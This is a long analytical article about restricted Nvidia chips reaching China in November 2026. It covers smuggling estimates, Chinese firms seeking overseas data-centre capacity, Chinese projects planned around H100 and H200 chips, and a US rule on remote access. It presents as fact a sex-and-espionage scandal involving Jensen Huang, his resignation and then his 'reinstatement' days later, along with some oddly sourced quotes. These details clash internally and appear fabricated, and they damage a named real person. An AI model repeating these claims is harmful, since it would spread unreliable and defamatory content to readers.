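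SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a larger figure on 12 November 2026. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure leaves out chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20. That much power would run about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 750,000 Blackwells at about 2 kilowatts each. The Blackwells would have the computing power of 1.7 million H100s.

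The estimate comes from a supply-chain model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number installed in data centres outside China. It consistently finds many more chips made than installed, and concludes that a large part of the difference went to China. The method's weakness is that it can count chips as smuggled when the firm has only failed to find them, for example because they are in a warehouse or an unannounced data centre.

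*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, provides some supporting evidence. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore gives an idea of how much equipment reaches China through other countries.

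Much of this trade could be legal, since ordinary servers fall into the same customs category. SemiAnalysis uses price to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines, and the average jumped in 2026. The firm estimates this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At Indosat's price, $11 billion would buy about 250,000 Blackwell chips, which would need roughly half a gigawatt of power. The public statistics therefore support perhaps a third of the firm's total, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders cannot check.

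Even so, the estimate is consistent with others. The Institute for Progress's figure of 22% for smuggled chips comes to about one million H100 equivalents. All three groups rely partly on the same press reports and court cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But a total in the high hundreds of thousands or more now looks much more likely than one in the tens of thousands, as US officials believed in 2025.

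Smuggled chips are probably less useful for training than the same number in a rented data centre. A million H100 equivalents spread over many buyers, a few servers at a time, cannot train one large model together. The Super Micro allegations suggest that some buyers may have obtained thousands at once, but nobody has published an estimate of how the chips are distributed.

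## The rush for overseas capacity, 1 to 16 November 2026

Nvidia had already given Chinese companies a reason to hurry at the start of November. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers using its chips that they must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper's five sources said the limit applied only to new contracts, as Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Nvidia had never imposed such a limit before. It neither confirmed nor denied the limit when AFP asked.

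Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed the limit on by word of mouth, so its exact meaning is unclear. If it covers only new business, a provider in Johor that orders 10,000 chips can rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* interprets it as a share of a provider's overall business, which would be much harsher because a provider that already earned 70% of its revenue from Chinese customers might be unable to sign any new ones.

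Even the milder version could reduce supply. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported that a Singapore company had told the Financial Times it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. If the Johor provider could find non-Chinese customers for only 2,000 chips, it could rent about 1,920 to Chinese customers and would have little reason to order the other 6,000. Chinese customers would also compete for a fixed quota at each provider, which would go to the first to sign.

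### The scandal and Huang's resignation

Jensen Huang resigned about two weeks after the scandal around him began, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*. He made his admission on Sunday 8 November. The New York Times identified the woman as Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, and reported that US authorities considered her a Chinese intelligence asset.

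Her business mattered more to Chinese AI companies than the affair did, because Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers. Two people told Reuters that she had business dealings and investment links with some of China's biggest technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Singapore business filings also show that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company with ties to Megaspeed, received financing from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The scandal therefore drew attention to the overseas rental business and some of its largest customers.

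China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Reuters could not independently verify it, and US officials had provided no evidence for it by 13 November, according to Ng (2026) in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*. Megaspeed denied illegally diverting chips to China.

There is no public finding that Jensen Huang broke export law, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded to know whether Nvidia had knowingly helped restricted chips reach China. Ng's article describes Huang as the target of a suspected foreign intelligence operation, not as a suspect in a smuggling case.

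Reports of a second affair, with a senior Nvidia executive who answered to him, also contributed to Huang's departure. They emerged on Wednesday 11 November. The board met that day to consider removing him, a person familiar with the matter said in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November without giving a reason, and reinstated him on 23 November.

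The rush began before Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia was announced. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) carried the Reuters report at 07:26 UTC on 12 November and called Huang Nvidia's chief executive. *Urgent* (2026), a flash on the resignation from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, followed nearly seven hours later, at 14:07 UTC. According to a filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), the board had accepted the resignation on 11 November, so Huang may already have left when Reuters published its report. But the companies must have been reacting to the scandal, to what they thought Washington would do about it, or to something older, because nobody had yet announced his exit.

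### What Reuters's sources said

The report relied on three people familiar with the matter, none of whom agreed to be named. They described four things:

- A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in Nvidia capacity overseas. The sources would not identify it.
- Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving capacity.
- Smaller AI labs were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers of rented computing power in South-east Asia. Two of the three people said this.
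- Traders and intermediaries had started stockpiling restricted chips in China's grey market, because buyers feared a wider US crackdown on smuggling. Two of the three said this as well.

None of these is a signed contract for overseas capacity. The cloud provider was discussing the idea internally, the labs were considering it, and the companies that had gone furthest had made enquiries. Reuters gave no number of chips, price or operator's name. It described only the grey-market traders as building up stock. The story's first sentence, which says that companies "are trying to rent" capacity, is more accurate than the headline's "rush".

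Many outlets carried the story, but The Business Times and AsiaOne ran the same Reuters text, so they don't confirm it independently. The report is still credible, because Reuters had three sources and they described what one would expect worried customers to do, but it establishes less than its headline suggests. Chinese customers in the region typically commit to a data centre for five to seven years, so it would also be surprising if a large deal that began with a phone call on 9 November had been ready to sign by the 12th.

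Reserving early makes sense if a company expects new rules to spare existing contracts. Nvidia's own limit spared them, and a company might have hoped that Washington would do the same. Reserving early would also be cheap compared with missing out. Tencent's deal in Japan cost $80,000 a chip. If that covers five years, each chip costs about $1,300 a month, and a developer that reserved 10,000 chips two months before it needed them would waste about $27 million.

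Buying the same chips in China would cost far more. In October, a set of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell product, cost about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China, according to Financial Times figures reported by Sputnik. Sputnik calls the set "rack-scale", but a full 72-chip rack costs about $3 million even outside China, so the prices are probably for an eight-chip server. On that assumption, a developer that had to buy 10,000 chips in China would need 1,250 servers and would pay about $2.75 billion more than the international price. The $27 million is about 1% of that difference, but it protects the developer only if the contract survives the new rules.

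### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rules Reuters's sources talked about were in the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), the bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. The sources said companies feared the scandal would give the bill political momentum.

Descriptions of the bill differ on how much it would do by itself. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) says it would prohibit foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a licence. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government could use the bill's power only after determining that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* says the bill authorizes the Commerce Secretary to regulate remote access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler of New York,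 also spoke of giving the department authority, in a statement on Capitol Releases. If the last three are right, passing RASA would not have cut anyone off immediately, because the department would still have had to decide what to restrict.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and 39 members did not vote, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill got 94% of the votes cast. The Senate then referred it to its Banking Committee, where a companion bill from Senator David McCormick had been pending since 17 December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate still had not acted when Reuters published its story on 12 November 2026, ten months after the House vote.

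RASA had plenty of supporters in November but needed a push in the Senate, and the companies had good reasons to think the scandal could provide one. Huang had personally lobbied President Trump to ease chip restrictions and was the best-known critic of tighter ones. If he lost influence, the bill's opponents would lose their strongest advocate. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress on restricting chip exports to China, according to China Money Network.

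Congress could also act quickly through its annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach other measures. Since July, they had been working to add three China chip measures to the 2026 bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thought stricter controls could arrive by the end of the year.

Events in Congress partly justified the companies' fear. By late November many Republicans had joined Democrats in promising tighter export controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). On 3 December the Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports from Politico. Scott was the last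 lawmaker whose agreement was needed to add them to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, contains language on remote access that McCormick backed.

The Senate had not passed RASA by then, and the defence bill was not yet law, but a version of RASA's central idea had moved from a bill waiting in committee to one that Congress almost always passes. The scandal probably helped. Nvidia had lobbied in 2025 to keep a similar chip measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defence bill. At a hearing on 3 December, the bill's champion, Senator Jim Banks, confronted Huang about this and added, "now you're saying you're for it?" Under less pressure, Nvidia might have kept fighting. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections in early November may also have helped.

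### Share prices on 13 November

Investors seem to have shared the companies' worry about access to chips. On Friday 13 November, Z.ai fell 10% in Hong Kong and MiniMax fell 8.2%, according to Sputnik's *中国人工智能指数在英伟达CEO辞职后下跌* (2026). Both develop AI models and need a lot of computing power. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, fell between 3.1% and 3.5%. Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Reuters that further US limits on chips could hurt Chinese companies with language-model businesses.

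Companies that might gain from those limits did better. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was up 1.2% by the lunch break and on course for a gain of about 22% for the week, its best in six months, China Money Network reports in a summary of Reuters's market story. Another Chinese chipmaker, Hygon, was heading for a 7% weekly gain. Cambricon had therefore already risen by more than 20% before Friday, when Chinese investors could first trade on Huang's resignation. That rise came in the same days when companies were calling data-centre operators.

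That pattern fits a fear of tighter controls but doesn't prove it. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading on 12 November and pulled the wider US market down, so some of Friday's losses in Hong Kong were probably part of a general sell-off in AI shares. Not all Chinese chipmakers gained that day, either. An index of Chinese semiconductor companies fell 1.75%, and the memory chipmaker CXMT fell 2.4%.

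Shares in some hardware suppliers fell for a different reason from those of Z.ai and MiniMax, which were exposed to losing American chips. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink make optical transceivers, the parts that send data through fibre between servers, and sell many of them to the United States. Reuters reported that Washington was working on a measure that could bar imports of new Chinese transceivers, and the two companies were afraid of losing American customers.

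### The suppliers who said they were unaffected

On Monday 16 November, several Chinese companies told investors that Huang's resignation had not affected them. Global Times' *Several Chinese tech firms report no disruption from Nvidia CEO's exit* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, presented their statements as an answer to foreign media that had predicted new US restrictions and "potential disruptions". It named four companies:

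| Company | What it sells | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Sharetronic Data Technology | AI computing services, storage equipment and smart devices | It buys equipment through lawful channels that don't depend on one person |
| Zhuhai Bojay Electronics | Automated testing and assembly equipment | Production is normal and the matter is not directly related to its core business |
| Hongfucheng | Materials for cooling and electromagnetic shielding | Orders and deliveries are on schedule |
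| Desay SV Automotive | Electronics for cars | No impact, and it also uses chips from Qualcomm and Horizon Robotics |

Most of these companies differ from those Reuters described. Bojay and Hongfucheng make equipment and materials, and Desay SV puts chips in cars, so none of the three needs to rent 10,000 Nvidia chips in Johor to train a model. Sharetronic comes closest because it sells computing services, but it was describing how it buys equipment and said nothing about reservations abroad.

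The two accounts also concern different things, so both can be true. The companies were telling investors whether a change of chief executive had disrupted their business, which would have been surprising after one working day. Reuters's sources were describing preparations for a law that Congress had not yet passed. A cooling supplier can be operating normally while a cloud provider worries about the next year.

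Some of the statements were more cautious than the headline. Hongfucheng said that a change in a customer's strategy could still affect purchasing and the allocation of orders. Sharetronic said it would develop more options based on Chinese computing technology in response to changes in the supply chain.

Chinese computing firms had seen no significant movement in the price of Nvidia chips, according to Global Times. Large-scale stockpiling by traders should have raised prices, so this is a small piece of evidence that the stockpiling Reuters reported had been modest up to then. But Global Times doesn't name the firms or say which chips they meant, and a company has little reason to discuss the price of smuggled servers with a state newspaper.

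### How much of the rush the scandal explains

Reuters's sources attributed the rush to the scandal, and the timing fits. But Chinese companies would have had good reasons to reserve overseas capacity that month even without the scandal.

Nvidia's limit is one of them. The Financial Times' sources said the company had been telling its customers about it "in recent months", according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), so the limit predates the two-week scandal. Some operators, and probably some of their Chinese customers, would have known about the quota before the press did. After 3 November it was public, and a company that wanted part of the 49% a provider could sell to Chinese customers had reason to contact the provider that week.

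Washington had also been moving against rental for most of the year. The House passed RASA in January, and in June House members introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could get round export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". BIS had been mapping Chinese rentals since August.

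BIS filed its rule on 16 November, eight days after Huang's confession. That was probably too short a time to research, write and clear a detailed export rule, so officials had very likely been working on it before the scandal. The Business Times had reported by 12 November that Trump officials were discussing tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had earlier stalled a crackdown on chip diversion. The scandal may have affected when officials filed the rule, by making such stalling harder to defend. Reuters's sources mentioned RASA but not a coming BIS rule, so their account gives no sign that the companies knew how close the rule was.

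Ordinary demand also makes it hard to tell how many enquiries the scandal added. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to add 1.8 million H100 equivalents of rented computing power during 2027, or about 35,000 a week. Companies that plan to grow at that rate contact data-centre operators all the time. Reuters did not publish how many enquiries operators received in a normal week or how many they received after 8 November, so the two can't be compared.

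The scandal therefore probably explains why companies hurried to reserve computing power better than why they wanted it. It gave them a reason to reserve in November what they might otherwise have reserved over the winter. Nvidia's limit, which had started earlier, also encouraged them to hurry. The evidence that the scandal drove buying is stronger in the grey market, where Nvidia's limit on cloud providers had no direct effect and the sources linked stockpiling to fear of a smuggling crackdown. Even there, the price of an H200 server had tripled in the year before the scandal, so traders were already profiting from scarcity.

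## The $3.2 billion of Chinese projects planned around restricted chips

Some Chinese companies looked for capacity abroad, while others planned to run restricted chips at home. On 13 November 2026, the day after Huang resigned, Reuters published a review of computing projects inside China that relied on the H100, H200 and H800. The review, *Exclusive-Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026), drew on more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It valued the projects and equipment agreements at more than 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) in total.

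Many of the buyers are little known, including universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. The universities' own purchases are tiny compared with Reuters's total. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about 12 million yuan. The real number could be higher, because buyers often include Nvidia chips in large orders with other products. But even ten times that spending would be only about 0.5% of the total, so data centres probably account for nearly all of the money.

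### The Gansu site and other projects

Reuters did not name any of the projects or their owners. Its main example was a converted commercial site in the north-western Chinese province of Gansu that was expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year. Two days later the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia identified a likely match in *西工大购芯片公告消失 两百亿项目生变* (2026). A tender for the Yunjing computing centre in Gansu's Jingtai county had the same cost and amount of equipment as the site Reuters described.

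The owner, Jingtai County Yunjing Intelligent Computing Technology, planned to turn a commercial building in a business park into a data centre. Its tender of 22 June 2026 lists about 3,072 H100s or H200s in 384 servers, to be installed before November, and sets completion for 13 December. In July a consortium led by a Shaanxi construction company won the contract for 1.156 billion yuan. The company's parent confirmed this to investors, according to 第一财经's *陕建股份：子公司中标11.56亿元智算中心项目* (2026). A local newspaper reported in August that work had started. Neither Reuters nor Radio Free Asia could establish whether any chips had arrived.

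The contract may be too small to pay for H200s. Sellers in China were asking 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in October, so 384 servers would cost 2.3 billion yuan, twice the value of the whole contract. A year earlier, they would have cost about 770 million yuan, which the contract could have covered. It might still cover H100s. Shenzhen University paid 256,600 yuan each for three of them in September, and 3,072 at that price would cost about 790 million yuan, not including the rest of the servers. The contract covers engineering, procurement and construction, but it may leave out the chips. If it includes H200s, the owner probably budgeted for prices that sellers no longer offered.

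The centre would be useful for training a fairly large model, but it is small for its province. Gansu's main data-centre cluster, at Qingyang, had 306,000 petaflops by October, according to *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破30万P* (安, 2026). One petaflop is about the speed of one H100 on 16-bit numbers. If Qingyang uses the same measure, the Jingtai site would have about 1% of its capacity. Qingyang is also trying to build a complete system of Chinese chips, models and software, according to 安's July 2026 article on the cluster, so Jingtai's reliance on Nvidia does not represent everything Gansu is building.

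Earlier investigations named more projects, although Reuters did not say which of them, if any, it included in the 23 billion yuan. NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters story from December 2025, describes four. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* recounts a July 2025 Bloomberg investigation that found plans for 39 data centres in western China with more than 115,000 restricted chips. The last two rows of the table come from that investigation, and 3DTested's copy of the article has the details.

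| Site | Owner | Planned chips | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jingtai county, Gansu | Jingtai County Yunjing Intelligent Computing Technology | About 3,072 H100s or H200s | Under construction in August 2026 |
| Binhai county, Jiangsu | A company owned by the county government | 384 H200s | Tender in July 2025, with delivery due by the end of that year |
| Urumqi, Xinjiang | Urumqi Jiangsuan | More than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei chips | Tender in June 2025 |
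| Burqin county, Xinjiang | Not named | 100 servers with H100s or H200s, plus 1,000 servers with Chinese chips | Plan announced in October 2024 |
| Hubei province | Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology | 128 H200 servers for the telecoms company China Unicom | Filing in October 2025, with installation due by March 2026 |
| Yiwu county, Xinjiang | State-owned, company not named | About 80,500 H100s and H200s | Plan reported in July 2025 |
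| Western China | Nyocor | About 5,000 H100s, 2,000 of them in the first phase | Plan reported in July 2025 |

A tender or investment plan is weak evidence that a data centre exists. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that Nvidia raised this objection to Bloomberg's findings in 2025, saying that posting a web page about restricted products was different from building and running a data centre. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no smuggling network able to gather 100,000 chips in one place. Later estimates of smuggling make such numbers more plausible for China as a whole, but it would still be extraordinary for one county to have obtained 80,500 chips.

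### What the $3.2 billion measures

The total counts plans that nobody has paid for alongside signed contracts and data centres that are already running. It also includes buildings, power systems and other infrastructure, so it is not the amount China spent on restricted chips. Baptista does not break the total down by stage or say how much of it was for chips.

The Jingtai contract works out at about 376,000 yuan per planned chip, including the building work. At that rate, 23 billion yuan would pay for roughly 61,000 chips, or fewer if the contract price excludes the chips themselves. Even 61,000 H100s would be only 1.3% of the 4.6 million H100 equivalents that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have at the end of 2026.

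Reuters probably left out some of the largest earlier plans. At Jingtai's cost per chip, the 115,000 chips in the 39 data centres Bloomberg reported on would cost about 43 billion yuan, nearly twice Reuters's total. Some of those plans may have shrunk or lapsed, or their owners may have published only part of the cost.

The dollar conversion adds a smaller uncertainty. Reuters's figure of $3.2 billion for 23 billion yuan implies a rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The Associated Press used a rate of about 6.64 on 19 November to convert Alibaba's capital spending in Chan (2026), *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. At that rate, 23 billion yuan is nearly $3.5 billion.

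Even the full $3.2 billion in the Reuters review is modest for this industry. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on buildings, equipment and other capital goods between July and September 2026, and at that rate it would spend as much as the Reuters total in about six weeks. Some of the Reuters total may also never be spent. The review is therefore better evidence of how widely demand for restricted chips had spread than of how much computing power China was getting from them.

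### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Jensen Huang said at an investor event on 6 October 2025 that US export controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to zero, according to Caixin Global's *US export ban wipes out Nvidia's China market, CEO says* (2025). That seems hard to reconcile with billions of yuan of projects built around its chips. The research firm IDC, however, put Nvidia at 34% of AI accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026, and Hutong Research's analyst put it at 55% of the AI chip market in 2025.

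These figures count different things:

- Huang was talking about Nvidia's own sales of data-centre chips in China at that moment. Smuggled or resold chips don't count because Nvidia did not sell them to the Chinese customer, and chips already running in China don't count either.
- IDC counts shipments over six months. An accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations, and a weak one adds as much to a count of shipments as a powerful one.
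- Hutong's estimate covers all of 2025, including the months before April when Nvidia could still sell the H20 without a licence. It is a share of the market, which could mean the number of chips or the money spent on them.

Suppose Chinese customers receive 100 accelerators in six months, of which 34 are Nvidia chips bought through resellers and the rest are Chinese. Nvidia's share could correctly be reported as zero, counting only its direct sales, or as 34%, counting all shipments. If each Nvidia chip is twice as powerful as the average Chinese one, Nvidia also provides 51% of the new computing power.

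Nvidia's share probably fell between 2025 and 2026, but the 55% and 34% figures can't show by how much because the two firms may have used different definitions. Huang's figure of zero was out of date by the time of the Reuters review because Nvidia had since made its licensed sales to China.

### How the chips could have reached the sites

The documents do not show how restricted chips reached the projects, or whether most of them arrived. Baptista reports that the projects have not been linked to Megaspeed or to the allegations involving Jensen Huang. Still, the type of chip limits the ways it could have reached the projects.

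An H800 could have entered China lawfully before October 2023. An H100 is much less likely to have done so, because the first controls already covered it. The first licensed H200s reached the mainland only in August 2026, so if the 384 H200s for Binhai county arrived by the end of 2025 as planned, they almost certainly came through the grey market. The Jingtai centre could in theory have obtained licensed H200s, but few Chinese companies had US approval to buy them and Beijing was keeping most of those chips out.

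Universities were also using H200s before those deliveries. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, the blacklisted university in Xi'an, awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. The contracts were worth about 441,000 yuan each, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters that the US should pay more attention to who ultimately uses the computing power. When a regional data centre rents out its chips, the name on the purchase contract gives little indication of who uses them.

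Public records may become less useful for tracking these purchases. The university's notices for two H200 purchases disappeared from its website after the media reported on them, and a source told Radio Free Asia that future notices might circulate only internally.

### Delay, failed supply and redesign

Reuters described the projects as at risk of delays, supply disruptions and costly redesigns. Those risks apply mainly to sites still waiting for chips. A data centre that already has its H100s can keep running them when US rules tighten, though it may struggle to get replacements. The 23 billion yuan includes finished installations, so the headline's claim that Huang's exit imperilled $3 billion of projects overstates the amount at risk.

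Delay is expensive because a finished building earns nothing without chips. In July, two suppliers quoted the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences 10 yuan an hour per H800, according to Radio Free Asia. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts come to about 11 yuan an hour per H200, assuming it had exclusive use of each server 24 hours a day. At 10 yuan an hour, 3,072 chips rented around the clock would bring in about 22 million yuan a month. The owner in Jingtai would lose up to that much revenue for every month the chips were late, while still paying interest on any loans for the building.

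If the chips never arrive, the owner can look for another seller, leave the building empty or redesign the site around Chinese processors. A redesign would affect three parts of the project.

Huawei's chips use the company's own software platform, CANN, instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Common AI tools work with both, so the main task in switching is to rewrite the low-level code that developers have tuned for Nvidia. A data-centre owner can't do this alone, because the code belongs to its customers. The owner would have to persuade them to switch or find new customers who already use Huawei's chips, possibly at a lower rent.

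In a typical H100 server, eight chips exchange data over Nvidia's own fast links, and a separate network connects the servers. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical links and needs nearly 7,000 optical transceivers. An owner who had already bought equipment for Nvidia servers might have to replace switches and cables and rearrange the racks to switch to Huawei's system. Developers would also have to change how they split a model between chips, since they try to keep the parts that exchange the most data on the fastest links.

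Ten CloudMatrix systems would provide about as much arithmetic speed as the 3,072 H100s planned for Jingtai, but they would draw about 5.6 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 3.9 megawatts for the Nvidia servers. The owner would need a larger electricity connection and more cooling, or would have to accept less computing power.

Chinese chips may also do less useful work than their arithmetic speed suggests. DW (2026) reports that the H200 is considered much more efficient than the Ascend 910C for training advanced models at large scale. Redesign would be easier at places like Burqin, where the original plan already had ten servers of Chinese chips for every Nvidia server. An owner there could give up the smaller Nvidia cluster and add more Chinese servers, if it could get them.

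Beijing, like Washington, can force developers to redesign a project. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. According to TechInformed, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would review projects further along individually. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* reports that at least one project in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips was suspended.

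That guidance could affect many of the projects Reuters found, since most Chinese data centres have received some state money. But The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) notes that Reuters's sources did not know whether it applied nationwide. Seven months later, Jingtai's owner openly asked for H100s or H200s, so the project was relying on chips that neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted it to have. The project may have had no state funding, or local officials may have tolerated the choice.

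### Whether Huang's exit added to the risk

Baptista suggests that Huang's departure could make the projects more vulnerable because Nvidia would have less influence over US lawmakers. This is plausible for the H200, since Huang had helped persuade Trump to allow its sale. His departure matters much less for the H100 and H800, because his lobbying had not won permission to sell either chip freely to China. Projects that relied on them already had to find other suppliers.

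Even for the H200, Nvidia's influence in Washington could help only with US controls, not with Beijing's acceptance of the chips. Semafor's *China cools on Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Huang said in December 2025 he was unsure whether Beijing would accept the company's advanced chips if the US relaxed its controls. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November 2026 suggest he was right to doubt it, and more lobbying in Washington would not have moved them to Gansu.

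The timing also suggests that the scandal put these projects at risk more than Huang's resignation did, and that his exit by itself probably added little risk. Before Huang left, members of both parties were calling for chip-tracking requirements and more congressional oversight of exports, and three Republican committee chairs had asked him for a briefing on his contacts with the alleged Chinese operative, AsiaOne reports. Tracking would seriously threaten sites that depend on diverted chips, whoever ran Nvidia. The end of H200 shipments also directly reduced future supply, and Nvidia did not say they would resume when it reinstated Huang.

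Later reports did not show what happened to the projects. Nothing connected them to the Shanghai site, linked to Alice Huang, where Bloomberg had traced a rack of Blackwell chips. In early December, Jingtai had not yet reached its planned completion date of 13 December. Its prospects may even have improved, because Chinese companies that lost access to Nvidia chips abroad would have more reason to rent any already running in China.

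## The US rule on remote access, 16 to 19 November 2026

Four days after Reuters described the rush, the US government restricted the kind of rental that Chinese companies had been trying to reserve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on Monday 16 November, and it took effect on Thursday 19 November. It has two main parts. The first requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The second requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is.

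The 132-page rule is an "interim final" rule, meaning BIS put it into force before asking for public comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and can still change it.

### How the rule reaches a rented chip

US export law covers sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer", which is a change in who uses an item, or for what, within one foreign country. Renting out a chip did not count as any of these. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule still doesn't treat a login from Beijing as an export, but it attaches a condition to the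 chip being accessed.

A Taiwanese server maker that sells racks to an operator in Johor, for example, now needs a US licence before it ships if it knows that the operator will rent them to a developer in Beijing and the amount is large enough. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely. Officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores the signs, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also directs exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

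The operator may also need a licence. If it bought the chips for Japanese customers and later gives the Beijing developer access, the change of use counts as a transfer under the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The firm adds that the rule removes a common exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts. An Nvidia chip built into a foreign server therefore remains controlled.

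The rule covers customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, which includes China, Iran and North Korea. It treats a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese, and it applies even if the data centre is in Norway or Japan.

RASA would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access itself. It could therefore cover Chinese rentals at American sites, which the rule appears to leave alone because a chip that goes straight into service in Virginia, for example, never leaves the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned about this gap, which means Chinese companies could now move to American data centres.

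A foreign data centre that already has all its chips is another difficult case, because there may be no new shipment to license. Under the rule, such a data centre must get a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers "or face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that has finished building and can manage with its existing hardware.

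### The threshold of 12 million

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security has used for chip controls since October 2023. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips can do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds roughly comparable. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

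989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same. If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers, BIS uses the highest score. Nvidia also advertises speeds that a chip can reach only by skipping zeros in the data, but BIS does not use those.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives a limit of about 758 H100s. The table shows the same calculation for newer products, using Nvidia's specifications.

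| Hardware | TPP | Amount that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 758 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips |
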